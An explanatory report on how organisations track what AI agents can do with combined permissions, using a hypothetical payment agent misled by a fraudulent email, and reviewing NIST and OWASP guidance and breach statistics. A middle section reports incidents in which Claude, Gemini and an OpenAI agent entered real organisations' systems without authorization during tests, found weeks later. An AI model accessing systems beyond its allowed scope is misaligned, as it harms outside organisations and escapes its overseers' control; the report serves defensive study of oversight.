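The payment company could keep complete records of its agent's role, tokens and calls and still not know that the agent can redirect a payment. The role shows what someone approved (the agent's declared authority), and the logs show what the agent has done (its exercised authority). Neither shows its reachable authority, which is everything it could bring about from its present state.

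### Reviews that cover one permission at a time

In an access review, the manager of the supplier records confirms the agent's permission to edit them because she knows why the agent needs it. The payments manager confirms the permission to schedule payments. Together, the two permissions let the agent pay an account that nobody has checked, but no line on the review form covers this. Even if one person reviews both lines, she only has to check whether the agent needs each permission, and it needs both.

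The reviewer would need a list of what the permissions make possible together, which software could work out from rules like those in Spera's closure. Listing the original reason and an end date beside each permission would also help the reviewer spot access left over from a pilot.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock suggests reviewing permissions against evidence of use. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, software suggests removing it, and a person decides. Silverlock warns that an unused permission may be there for a rare recovery job. This method would probably find the pilot's forgotten access to the payments archive, but it would not flag the dangerous combination of permissions to edit records and make payments, because the agent uses both.

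Lists of permissions also leave out the people who can give an agent instructions. The Hacker News carries an example from Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents. A marketing department gives an agent broad access to customer data so that it can serve the whole team. John, a new employee with deliberately limited access, asks the agent why customers are leaving, and it returns details about individual customers that he could not have opened himself. The permissions listed for John and the agent are both correct, so to find the problem, a reviewer would need a record of who can instruct the agent as well as what it can access.

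Someone gave the agent in this example broad access and then opened it to people with narrow access, so Wing Security is too generous in saying that nothing was misconfigured. But the two decisions are in different places, and each looks reasonable there.

### Five normal log entries

Suppose the payment company's logs contain these entries for June:

| Time | Log | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
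| 2 June, 09:14 | Mail provider | `ap-mail` | Read message 8841 |
| 2 June, 09:15 | Supplier records | `svc-finance` | Updated bank details, supplier 2207 |
| 11 June, 10:02 | Mail provider | `ap-mail` | Read message 9127 |
| 11 June, 10:03 | Payments | `svc-finance` | Scheduled $4,850 to supplier 2207 |
| 12 June, 02:00 | Payments | `svc-batch` | Sent 38 payments, no errors |

The company has paid $4,850 into an account that no person checked. The agent copied the new bank details from message 8841 into the supplier record, and the payment system used them. The message may have been genuine, in which case the right supplier got the money, but the company still broke its own rules.

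Every log entry is normal. The agent's job includes reading supplier email, an administrator allowed it to edit records, the payment was under $5,000, and the batch runs every night. An investigator would have to connect entries from three logs over ten days and know where the payment system gets its account numbers. If the clerks' spreadsheet tool also uses `svc-finance`, the investigator cannot tell whether the agent made the edit.

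The problem would be easy to find if the second entry had two more fields, one for the source of the new bank details (message 8841) and one for the person who confirmed them (blank in this case). The company could then search for every payment that used emailed bank details nobody had confirmed.

### Who acted, for whom and why

Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that a security team cannot tell who authorized access to sensitive data, or why, if the log shows only that a service account opened it. He says the problem gets worse when an agent passes work to a second agent or an outside tool, because the employee who made the request may not know which systems that agent or tool used.

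The opposite mistake is to let an agent use a person's own login. The log then records the action under the name of someone who did not perform it and may not have known about it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their credentials. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account causes the same problem.

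In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax recommends giving every agent its own identity and, when it works for one person, including that person's identity in each request. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and both names appear in the logs. Thakker also warns about proxies, programs that add credentials to an agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. If several agents share one credential behind a proxy, they look identical in the logs.

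Part of the necessary technology exists. Silverlock explains that an OAuth token can name the program now acting and, nested inside that entry, the programs that acted before it. A sub-agent's token could therefore show that the payment agent had delegated the work and that a finance manager had started it.

The two names are not enough to explain a call, because the manager may have asked the agent to pay June's invoices and the agent may have edited a bank account while doing so. Silverlock's log would therefore also record the task, the operation, the data requested, the data actually reached, the decision on the request and the outcome. It would distinguish reading from changing or deleting, which ordinary application logs often fail to do.

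The software that enforces the rules should write this record, because a fraudulent email that misleads the agent can also distort the agent's account of what it did. That software can reliably record which task a call came from, but it cannot as easily determine whether the call served the task.

More detailed logs can expose information about employees and customers, but Silverlock argues that a useful log does not need every prompt and response. For the payment company, a message number would be enough to trace the bank details without copying the email.

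### Agents without an owner

A reviewer who does not recognise a permission needs someone to ask. For an employee's account, the reviewer can usually ask the employee or their manager, and the personnel department reports when the employee changes jobs or leaves. Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, tells PCQuest that agents may have no such process. A developer can create an agent inside a business application in under a minute, then change or delete it, without the central identity system recording it.

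Agents shared by several departments are especially likely to lack an owner. In another article in The Hacker News, Wing Security describes how teams change and new connections accumulate while a shared agent keeps its old access. Each department may know how it uses the agent without anyone knowing how all the departments use it.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent with this problem. Under a tight deadline, a team gives the agent an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent later changes supplier bank details during a routine "data fix", and the finance system approves the change automatically. No named sponsor is responsible for the agent, and the evidence is scattered across chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs.

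An inventory would help if each entry named an owner and listed the agent's purpose, accounts, tools, permitted users and end date. Desai recommends borrowing reconciliation from ordinary access management, where software compares the central list with the accounts that exist. For agents, the company could also compare the inventory with the tokens that its mail provider and other services have issued. A token with no matching entry would point to an agent that the company had missed or thought it had retired.

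The owner also needs to hear about changes to other systems. The inventory could describe the payment agent accurately without recording the payment system's update. If the entry had also listed the systems that use the agent's output, the engineers who installed that update would have known whom to tell.

### Records split between teams and suppliers

In Desai's example, a request passes through three agents. The first reads an email, the second opens a support ticket, and the third updates a database. Each system has its own security controls, but an attacker who takes over the email account may be able to reach the database through the agents. The teams responsible for the ticketing system and the database might never look at the email.

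One remedy is to attach the same task number to every call and have each system store it. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for carrying information about an authorization through a chain of people and agents. This remedy would help reconstruct Desai's example because all three steps belong to one request.

However, it would not connect the payment company's entries. The agent edited the record on 2 June as part of one task and paid the invoice on 11 June as part of another, so the two calls would have different task numbers. Only the bank details in the record for supplier 2207 connect the calls. To trace that link, the company would have to record where the details came from and which payments used them.

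Some steps will still be missing. Silverlock acknowledges that encrypted traffic, failed logging and activity outside the monitored systems leave gaps. A clerk's phone call to a supplier also leaves no trace unless the clerk records it, even though the call may be the only real check on the new account.

### Why no alert goes off

Many security alerts are triggered by a refused request, an unknown credential or unusual activity. The June entries contain none of these, because the credentials were valid, every request succeeded, and the company pays suppliers every day.

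Desai suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with its original task. An agent set up to update a database table should attract attention if it starts deleting entries or creating users, even if it has permission. An unusual order of steps could also trigger an alert.

Such monitoring would catch an abrupt change, but the payment agent's behaviour changed with approval. Once the administrator let it edit records, editing became part of its normal work. A supplier that changes banks will usually send another invoice soon afterwards, so a payment that follows an edit would not look unusual. The monitor would need a written rule against paying an account nobody has checked, and the data to tell whether a payment breaks that rule.

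### What surveys can show

There is little survey evidence on how many organisations have these records, and much of it comes from companies that sell the remedy. In advice aimed at company boards, Attribit reports that 23% of organisations have a formal strategy for managing agent identities. That figure means little without the sample, date and sponsor. It also doesn't show how many organisations know which agents they have, since one with a formal strategy may still miss half its agents, while a small firm without one may know all three of its agents and who looks after them.

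JumpCloud's survey of IT leaders at least has a known sample and sponsor, but its finding on human review does not show whether the organisations surveyed can trace an agent's actions.

Survey respondents cannot count agents they do not know about. If a survey asks how often agents have acted outside their intended scope, an organisation with poor logs may truthfully report no known cases, while one with good logs reports several. More reported cases could therefore reflect better detection rather than worse control.

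Statements from officials and security staff confirm that the problem exists. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities. Individual agencies may still have inventories, and his statement does not show how many agents are missing from them.

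An organisation could choose 100 logged agent calls at random and try to trace each one to a person, a task and an approval. The share it could not trace would measure its position better than a questionnaire would, though it would not account for calls missing from the logs.

### Ordinary privilege creep or a different problem

Security teams call it "privilege creep" when employees collect access as they change jobs or join temporary projects. In its August post, NIST treats many of the difficulties with agents as familiar problems of this kind. Shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad roles have troubled organisations for decades, and agents make them worse because they work faster and at greater scale. NIST acknowledges that agents also create new challenges, since they may try routes that nobody expected.

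Scott thinks agent privilege creep is a different problem. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and it may create another agent to do part of the job. Whoever approved the first agent could not have foreseen all the decisions about access that would follow. Immuta sells data-access controls, so it benefits if customers believe their existing tools are inadequate, but readers can judge the argument without trusting the company.

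Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that people disagree about whether standards should evolve or change radically, and that more of them favour evolution. This disagreement is about standards, so the majority could favour adapting OAuth and still believe that agents pose new problems.

More frequent reviews would solve only part of the problem, because speed is not the only difference. Weekly reviews would find forgotten permissions and ownerless agents sooner. But a manager who reviewed the payment agent's role every morning would still see two permissions that the agent needs, and nothing in the review would show what they allow together.

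Scott's explanation does not cover the payment agent either, because an agent that serves a single department and creates no other agents can still pay an account that nobody has checked. Serving several people mainly makes it harder to tell whom an agent acted for, and creating other agents mainly makes it harder to keep an inventory of them. Older software had both problems to some extent, since shared service accounts have long hidden individual users and cloud systems routinely start programs that run for only minutes.

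More importantly, investigators used to be able to tell from an account's name what it did. A payroll program's service account did payroll, and they could read the code for details. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the same account may answer a question in the morning and change a bank record in the afternoon. Logs that don't state the purpose of an action were tolerable when a program had only one purpose, but they are much less useful for an agent.

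"Privilege creep" therefore describes growth in grants well, and the familiar remedies should reduce that growth. But an agent's reach or total effect can grow without any change in its permissions, and the term describes that poorly. A reader commenting under the NIST post similarly argues that an organisation can lose track of whether the work matches the original intent even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid.

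The established practices should still come first, because a company cannot record the purpose of an agent's calls if it cannot tell which calls the agent made.

### What NIST and OWASP ask organisations to record

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has published a top ten for applications that use agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes two entries that are directly relevant to the payment agent. Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) covers harmful uses of legitimate tools, such as when someone tricks an invoice agent into emailing confidential documents. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers inherited or misused access.

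The OWASP list identifies risks but does not prescribe a standard log. For ASI02, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, recommends that organisations be able to audit the whole chain of tool calls. *OWASP ASI03*, from another vendor, PointGuard AI, favours credentials limited to one task and a fixed time, with a separate authorization for each action. An organisation that followed both recommendations would know much more about what its agents had done, but it would still have to work out which permitted actions were dangerous together.

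NIST has gone further into record-keeping, though its work is unfinished. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), propose a project that would explore how to:

- distinguish agents from people in access systems;
- link each agent to the users it acts for;
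- link each action to the agent that took it, and show the data and outcomes that resulted;
- track where prompts and input data came from.

Tracking input data is the most useful of these for the June payment, because it would connect the new bank details to message 8841. The paper also raises the questions of how an agent can log its actions and intent in a form nobody can secretly alter, and how an organisation can tie those actions to a person's authorisation.

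One of its questions is close to the problem of accumulated authority: when an agent gains new tools, how should an organisation judge the sensitivity of the data it combines, and decide whether a user may see the combined answer? The draft leaves this open for comment. One standard under consideration is Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph. The graph could help reveal indirect routes but, as with Spera's rules, only those that someone had entered.

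The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal and temporary. There should also be a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy every principle.

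In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as open for comments, which the centre now reviews on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans to finish with a practice guide that includes working examples from its laboratory. Until then, a company can use the concept paper as a checklist, but must decide for itself which fields to log and how long to keep them.

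## When it comes to light: breach investigations and audits

If neither access reviews nor logs show what an agent could cause, a company may first find out when money or data goes missing. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, expects this to happen often. In Kolhe's scenario, after six months of inaction, forgotten credentials have piled up and nobody has documented which agent passed work to which. When an audit or a breach follows, the company has to do "forensic archaeology through decisions no one recorded". Kolhe leads product strategy for the AI agents business at Okta, which sells identity software, and gives no figures on how often this happens.

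A case supports the claim only if the agent's authority grew before the harm and nobody noticed that growth until the investigation. Several well-known incidents show only that someone noticed an action late.

### Working back from the harm

Suppose the email that gave the invented payment company new bank details for supplier 2207 was fake. On 3 July, the real supplier calls to ask about its unpaid invoice for $4,850. The payment system shows that the money went out on 12 June, but an investigator finds that the account number differs from the one the supplier reads out. She looks for the edit that changed the number and finds that `svc-finance` made it a minute after the agent read an email.

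That explains one payment, but the finance director will want to know how many others were misdirected. To answer, the investigator has to work out what `svc-finance` could have done since the day it was first able to both edit records and make payments. She concludes that it could have redirected any payment under $5,000, and she is probably the first person at the company to write this down.

An access review starts from a permission. An investigator starts from a result, traces what led to it, and then asks what else the same credential could have allowed. A reviewer could ask the same questions at any time, but answering them takes days and requires records from three teams, and that time and cooperation are much easier to get after a loss.

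Investigators can also stop too soon. If the company recovers the money, cancels the credential and issues a new one with the same role, the agent can redirect payments again.

### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case | When it happened | When someone found it | Who found it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Drift's OAuth tokens | Intruder active from March 2025; customer data taken 8–18 August | Public by 26 August 2025 | Google reported the thefts; its subsidiary Mandiant traced the intrusion back to March | Many lasting grants held in one place, the closest of the four to accumulated authority |
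| Claude in security tests | From April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | Anthropic, by rereading old transcripts | Late discovery of access that was open from the start |
| Gemini in security tests | May 2026 | July 2026; Google confirmed it on 18 September | Google or its testing partner (accounts differ) | Late discovery, and disclosure later still |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026; government told on 10 September | OpenAI, by reviewing old runs | Late discovery and slow notification |

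### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to other systems, such as their Salesforce customer database. Its owner, Salesloft, held an OAuth token for each connection. According to The Hacker News (2025), an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that the intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems, took customers' tokens and used them to enter those customers' Salesforce databases. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, cites Google for the August dates of the data theft. Google published its report on 26 August, according to Foulger's *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (2026).

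In this case, authority accumulated at the vendor. Each customer gave one application access to its own data, and Salesloft ended up with tokens for hundreds of companies. No customer's access review could have shown that total, because each customer saw only its own grant. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) concludes that any company granting "broad, persistent permissions" to outside applications is exposed when the vendor is compromised. Kolhe adds that tokens stayed active for months after the work that needed them had ended. Those tokens would be residual authority, but Kolhe does not say how many there were.

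The customers' grants may also have expanded. The Record reports that Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. A company that connected Drift before the sale had no reason to think its customer data might one day depend on the security of Salesloft's GitHub account.

However, the case is an imperfect example of an AI agent gaining authority. The intruder, not Drift's language model, chose what to take, and the same theft could have happened to any application that stored tokens. The problem may also have been visible before the investigation, since an administrator at any customer could have looked up which applications had access and how much. The investigation revealed the route from a GitHub account to those permissions.

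Salesloft did not say how the intruder got into the GitHub account. McDermott Will & Schulte date the theft of the tokens to between March and June, while the Cloud Security Alliance puts it in August. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September 2025, while Kolhe writes of more than 700 compromised organisations. Some of the difference may be because the first figure counts only companies that had confirmed an impact and the second counts all those whose tokens were exposed.

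A later breach at the web-hosting company Vercel was similar. Nudge Security, which sells software for finding such connections, says the attacker got into the company using a stolen token that a single employee had granted to an outside service, Context.ai.

### Discoveries in old test runs

In the other three cases, AI developers' own models entered systems without authorization during testing or training. All three cases came to light weeks or months later, but there is little sign that the agents' authority had grown.

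Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic identified 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents had happened in April, at least twelve weeks earlier. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet managed to contact the third.

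Anthropic accepts that it could have found the incidents sooner by reading the transcripts, which had been available throughout. It adds that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live would also have helped.

Claude's declared and reachable authority differed from the start; its access had not built up over time. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the test machines were connected to the internet although Claude had been told they were not. In one run, Claude obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems. By the strict measure used earlier, this was not accumulation, although it looks like it. Claude got to those systems through its own calls, so they were already within reach when the run began.

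Google's Gemini had similar accidents in May, also in tests run by Irregular, and again the unintended access was there from the start. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular explained that someone had given a fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain, and that some test environments were online by mistake.

Accounts differ on who found the Gemini incidents. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected them in July, whereas Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of that month. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported on them. Google said it had considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini's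 safety mechanisms had stopped the model. Counting from May to the September headlines therefore overstates the time to discovery by about seven weeks.

The dates are clearest for the Medicare case because the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of correspondence. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges it as a timeline. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public files from a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI's staff therefore took up to 54 days to learn of the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The email went unread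 for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had used no private account or password, and that the company had found no evidence of continuing access. If so, the agent gained no permissions while getting in and kept none afterwards. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent also used three other government websites, which officials described as authorised access to public information.

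The Australian government did not discover any of this itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not discovered the intrusions themselves either. They learned of them because an AI developer had kept its transcripts, searched them and got in touch.

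### What breach statistics measure

Four publicised cases cannot show what usually happens. Larger collections of breaches exist, but they answer a different question.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025. The affected organisation was first to detect the malicious activity in 52% of them, up from 43% the year before. It learned of the activity from an outside party in 34% and from the attackers in the remaining 14%, often through a ransom demand.

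These figures record who first noticed an intruder, so they are weak evidence about accumulated authority. If a company finds and removes excessive access during a review, Mandiant has no intrusion to investigate. An organisation that catches an intruder itself may still learn only afterwards how much access the stolen credential gave.

Figures on speed have the same limitation. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its detection, while IBM's annual survey of breached organisations gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The gap is smaller than it looks, because a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median. If a company detects nine intrusions after 10 days each and a tenth after 400 days, the median is 10 days and the average is 49. The two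 reports also study different organisations.

Neither figure shows how long the authority had existed. If the payment agent had been able to redirect payments for a year before anyone exploited it, and the company then detected the fraud within two weeks, a breach report would record only the two weeks.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of the 602 organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 92% is less striking because only 40% of all the organisations surveyed used access controls on their AI models and data. If the two questions are comparable, the attacked organisations still had weaker controls than the rest. But a missing control is a different problem from reasonable permissions that became dangerous in combination, and IBM lists ordinary causes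 such as compromised APIs and badly configured cloud services.

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) is larger, covering more than 22,000 breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier, as Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* notes. The DBIR cites the Drift thefts as a recent example. TechTarget quotes the DBIR as attributing many such incidents to weak authentication or "lack of least privilege enforcement for users or service accounts". This is the best support in the three reports for the idea that excessive access is behind many breaches, but it groups excessive access with missing login checks and old passwords.

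"Privilege misuse" accounts for only 3% of breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), down from 7% and 8% in the two previous editions. The report's categories describe how a breach happened, so an intruder with a stolen and overly broad token might well count under "system intrusion", which rose to 61%. The drop in privilege misuse therefore doesn't show that excessive access is becoming rare.

These figures also mostly predate the widespread use of agents. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and IBM's survey covers breaches up to February 2026.

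### The cases nobody counts

IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* covers a survey in which every organisation had suffered a breach. That sample suits a study of what breaches cost, but it creates a selection effect when studying how accumulated authority comes to light. It leaves out companies that found the problem early and fixed it, as well as companies that still have it and do not know.

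Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that can redirect payments. Twenty discover this authority while investigating a fraud. Another 180 find it by analysing permissions and fix it without telling anyone. The other 800 never find it. Breach investigations then account for 20 of 200 discoveries, or 10%. If only five companies had found it by analysis, the share would be 20 of 25, or 80%. The public record would show the same 20 frauds in both cases, so it cannot be used to work out the share.

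Some kinds of growth in an agent's authority are especially unlikely to lead to a breach report. When the payment agent sends a genuine new supplier $53,900 in a month without the required approval, the supplier has been paid and has no reason to complain. The company has broken its own rule, but there is no intruder, missing data or loss to investigate. A breach investigation would almost certainly miss this, but a scheduled audit would find it by adding up payments to each supplier.

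An incident that a company knows about may not become public. Google already knew about the Gemini incidents, but they became public only after a newspaper reported them. Developers that run millions of recorded tests can also search for old incidents in a way that most companies cannot, so their cases are probably overrepresented among known incidents.

### Authority found before any harm

Researchers have repeatedly found excess authority without waiting for a breach. The study of eight coding agents described earlier found that grants grew. Security teams also look for such problems by mapping chains of access with tools such as BloodHound.

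Kolhe mentions other possible counterexamples while arguing that agents need better identity controls. Unit 42, a security research group, disclosed how one agent could slip a stock trade into a routine response to another. Kolhe also lists four severe flaws in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. These flaws exposed data retrieved under one user's permissions to people who should not have seen it. All these cases count against the claim only if someone reported them before anyone exploited them, and Kolhe does not say whether anyone did.

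However, researchers mostly study products, and much of an agent's authority depends on how a particular company has connected them. An outsider is unlikely to discover that the payment company's software takes bank details from records its agent can edit. It is therefore plausible that researchers tend to be the first to find flaws in widely used products, while dangerous combinations inside a single company are more often found only during an investigation.

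Present evidence shows that breach investigations are one way accumulated authority comes to light, but nobody has measured whether they are often the first. Of the four cases, only Drift involved much accumulation. Companies could supply better evidence by searching all their agents for dangerous combinations and recording whether anyone already knew about each one and, if so, how they found out.

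### What an investigator needs to know about each action

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose a common way to assemble evidence about an agent's action. Their draft, submitted to the body that develops internet standards, asks four questions:

- Was the agent permitted to act?
- Which person authorised this exact action?
- What did the agent actually do?
- Did the software enforce the rules correctly?

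Records of an action may be held in different systems, so each would carry the same fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the action's exact content. If the records system's entry for a change to supplier 2207 has the same fingerprint as a clerk's signed approval, the investigator knows that both concern the same change. A different account number would produce a different fingerprint. Mih and colleagues warn that a match shows only that the records belong together, not that they are true or that the approval was sufficient.

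Under the draft, the checking software must also reject an approval signed after the action but presented as if it came first. This matters in an investigation because a clerk who realises on 3 July that nobody checked the new account may be tempted to fill in the form late.

An investigator also has to consider who kept the record. Mih and colleagues accept records that an agent's operator signs and stores, but point out that a regulator or an insurer may have no reason to trust those records. They would let the operator register a fingerprint of each record with an independent service, so that later changes would show. Australia's first information about the Medicare portal came from OpenAI's account of its own agent, which is one reason for the separate forensic investigation. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates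 AI systems, about a review of the transcripts.

The early draft has detailed rules only for the question about the authorising person, and its sections on the other three questions are placeholders. The draft also has no remedy against an organisation that refuses to keep records.

### Why a log of actions is not enough

Even perfect answers to those four questions would describe only the actions an agent took. To reconstruct its authority on an earlier date, an investigator has to know everything it could have done that day, including things it never tried, and a log of actions doesn't show unused permissions.

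The same log can also fit different histories. The five June entries from the payment company show the edit on 2 June and the payment to the new account on 11 and 12 June. Engineers installed an update that makes the payment system use supplier records, and the agent's calls and the log entries would be the same whether they installed it on 1 June or 8 June. But the agent could redirect payments on 5 June only if the update was installed on 1 June.

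The investigator has to check every payment since 1 June if the update was installed then, but she can leave out the first week if it was installed on 8 June. Only the engineers' installation record can show which date is right, and the engineers may not have thought of it as security evidence.

She would need several other dated records to establish the agent's authority on a particular day:

| What she has to establish | Where the evidence would be |
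|---|---|
| Which permissions the agent held | A history of its roles, scopes and stored approvals, including those since removed |
| What those permissions could lead to | Past versions and settings of connected systems |
| Who could influence the agent | Past lists of its users, and the messages and files it read |
| What earlier work was still running | A record of the jobs, tokens and sub-agents it had created |
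| How close it was to any limit | Running totals, such as payments to each supplier |

Many systems store only the current value of access settings. When an administrator changes a role, the only trace of the earlier version may be an entry in an administrative log that the company later deletes. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that the usual 90 days of storage leave investigators unable to see how a long intrusion began. One type of malware went undetected for an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases. Agents may need even longer histories, since a permission can be years old when someone first misuses it. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year, and the same minimum would make sense for changes to an agent's access.

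A company without these records may be unable to prove how far an intrusion went, and Mandiant notes that organisations in that position risk having to disclose the largest possible theft. For the payment company, that could mean warning every supplier whose record the agent had ever been able to edit, even if it had changed only one.

The Medicare case shows how knowing what data an agent could reach can settle a question that its logs leave open. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but the strength of that finding depends on how complete its transcripts are and how well it searched them. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal contained only aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, according to BOL News. If he is right, the agent could not have taken patient records from the portal, even if some transcripts are missing.

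## What a real-time model of combined authority must represent

An investigator has to reconstruct what an agent could do on a past date. If the payment company kept the same information up to date, software could work out what the agent can do now, before the next tool call runs. The company would need an authority model, a description of everything the agent can bring about. Software would update the model whenever a permission, a connected system or a running total changed.

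### Declared, exercised and reachable authority

Kalpaka, commenting in March 2026 on Nwaneri's *Your Agent Is Making Decisions Nobody Authorized* (2026), a post on a site for programmers, proposed a simple version. Software would compare two graphs of the agent's resources and permissions, one showing the access the company has declared and the other showing the access the agent has used. The difference between the two graphs would be the company's exposure.

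The post starts with an investment fund that runs five strategies, each within its own risk limit, but has no limit on their combined risk. Kalpaka points out that a fund must at least file its holdings every quarter, which exposes any gap between its stated strategy and its positions. Most agent systems never make such a comparison.

For the payment agent, however, the two graphs would match. The company approved editing supplier records and scheduling payments, and the agent does both. Payment to an unchecked account would not appear in either graph until it had happened, and then only if the graph recorded results as well as calls. The company therefore also has to calculate the agent's reachable authority, which allows more comparisons:

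| Comparison | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared but not exercised | Access the agent may not need | The pilot's role for reading the payments archive |
| Exercised but not declared | A missing approval or a control that failed | A payment through a token missing from the inventory |
| Reachable but not declared | Results that nobody approved, before they happen | Paying an account that nobody has checked |
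| Declared but not reachable | Approvals that could take effect later | Permission to delete records in a database behind a firewall |

Kalpaka proposes removing an access path from the exercised graph after the agent has not used it for several reviews, and describes this as the capability fading. That is reasonable for a record of use, but an unused permission still belongs in the reachable set until someone withdraws it.

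Kalpaka also suggests measuring what new things a system can do after a series of actions. The agent's own calls cannot expand what it can reach, so the measurement is mainly useful when someone else makes a change. The company could run it whenever an administrator edits the agent's role or engineers update the payment system, and ask someone to approve or prevent any newly possible result.

A rule makes an action impossible for an agent only if software enforces the rule on every route to that action. In an example from Shajari, a research agent is technically able to write a valid order to a broker but has no authority to place it. The agent cannot place the order if every order must go through a gateway that refuses it. But if the agent also has the broker's password, it can bypass the gateway, so the model should include placing the order in the agent's reachable authority.

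### Ten things the model has to record

Each requirement in this table comes from a failure that a simpler model would miss.

| What to record | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Joint dependencies | Editing and paying each pass review, but together they allow payment to an unchecked account |
| Current state | A nightly export keeps running after the agent loses permission to create it |
| Expiry and context of grants | A role for a six-week pilot still works a year later |
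| Origin and sensitivity of data | An account number from an unverified email ends up in a payment |
| Delegation | A sub-agent uses its own, wider permissions to do what the payment agent asks |
| Rules of outside systems | An update makes the payment system take bank details from supplier records |
| Influence on people | A clerk approves whatever the agent recommends |
| Running totals | Eleven small payments pass a monthly limit |
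| Irreversibility | Nobody cancels a wrong payment before the bank sends it |
| Uncertainty | A payment request times out, and nobody knows whether the money went |

The model must record more about each grant than a role name. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends naming the resource, the operation, any limits on values, the expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it still needs. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds the purpose, the kind of data, the recipient and a condition that must still hold. The payment agent's grant might let it change the bank details of supplier 2207 for one support ticket, until five o'clock, provided that nobody has changed the record since the clerk approved the edit.

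The condition matters because a grant with only an expiry date can stay in force too long. Surapani and colleagues describe a token that has not expired but is no longer valid at step 47 because the workflow has changed. A company can also limit how many times an approval can be used. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' access rules, a reviewer can approve one exact call, and the approval ends once the agent tries that call, even if the tool fails.

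*Agenra* also tracks where each value in a call came from, and requires a new approval when identical text comes from a new source. If a clerk approves an account number that a supplier gave over the phone, the approval would not cover the same number in a later email. This seems fussy when the numbers match, but the software never has to infer whether a clerk's check applies to a value the clerk hasn't seen.

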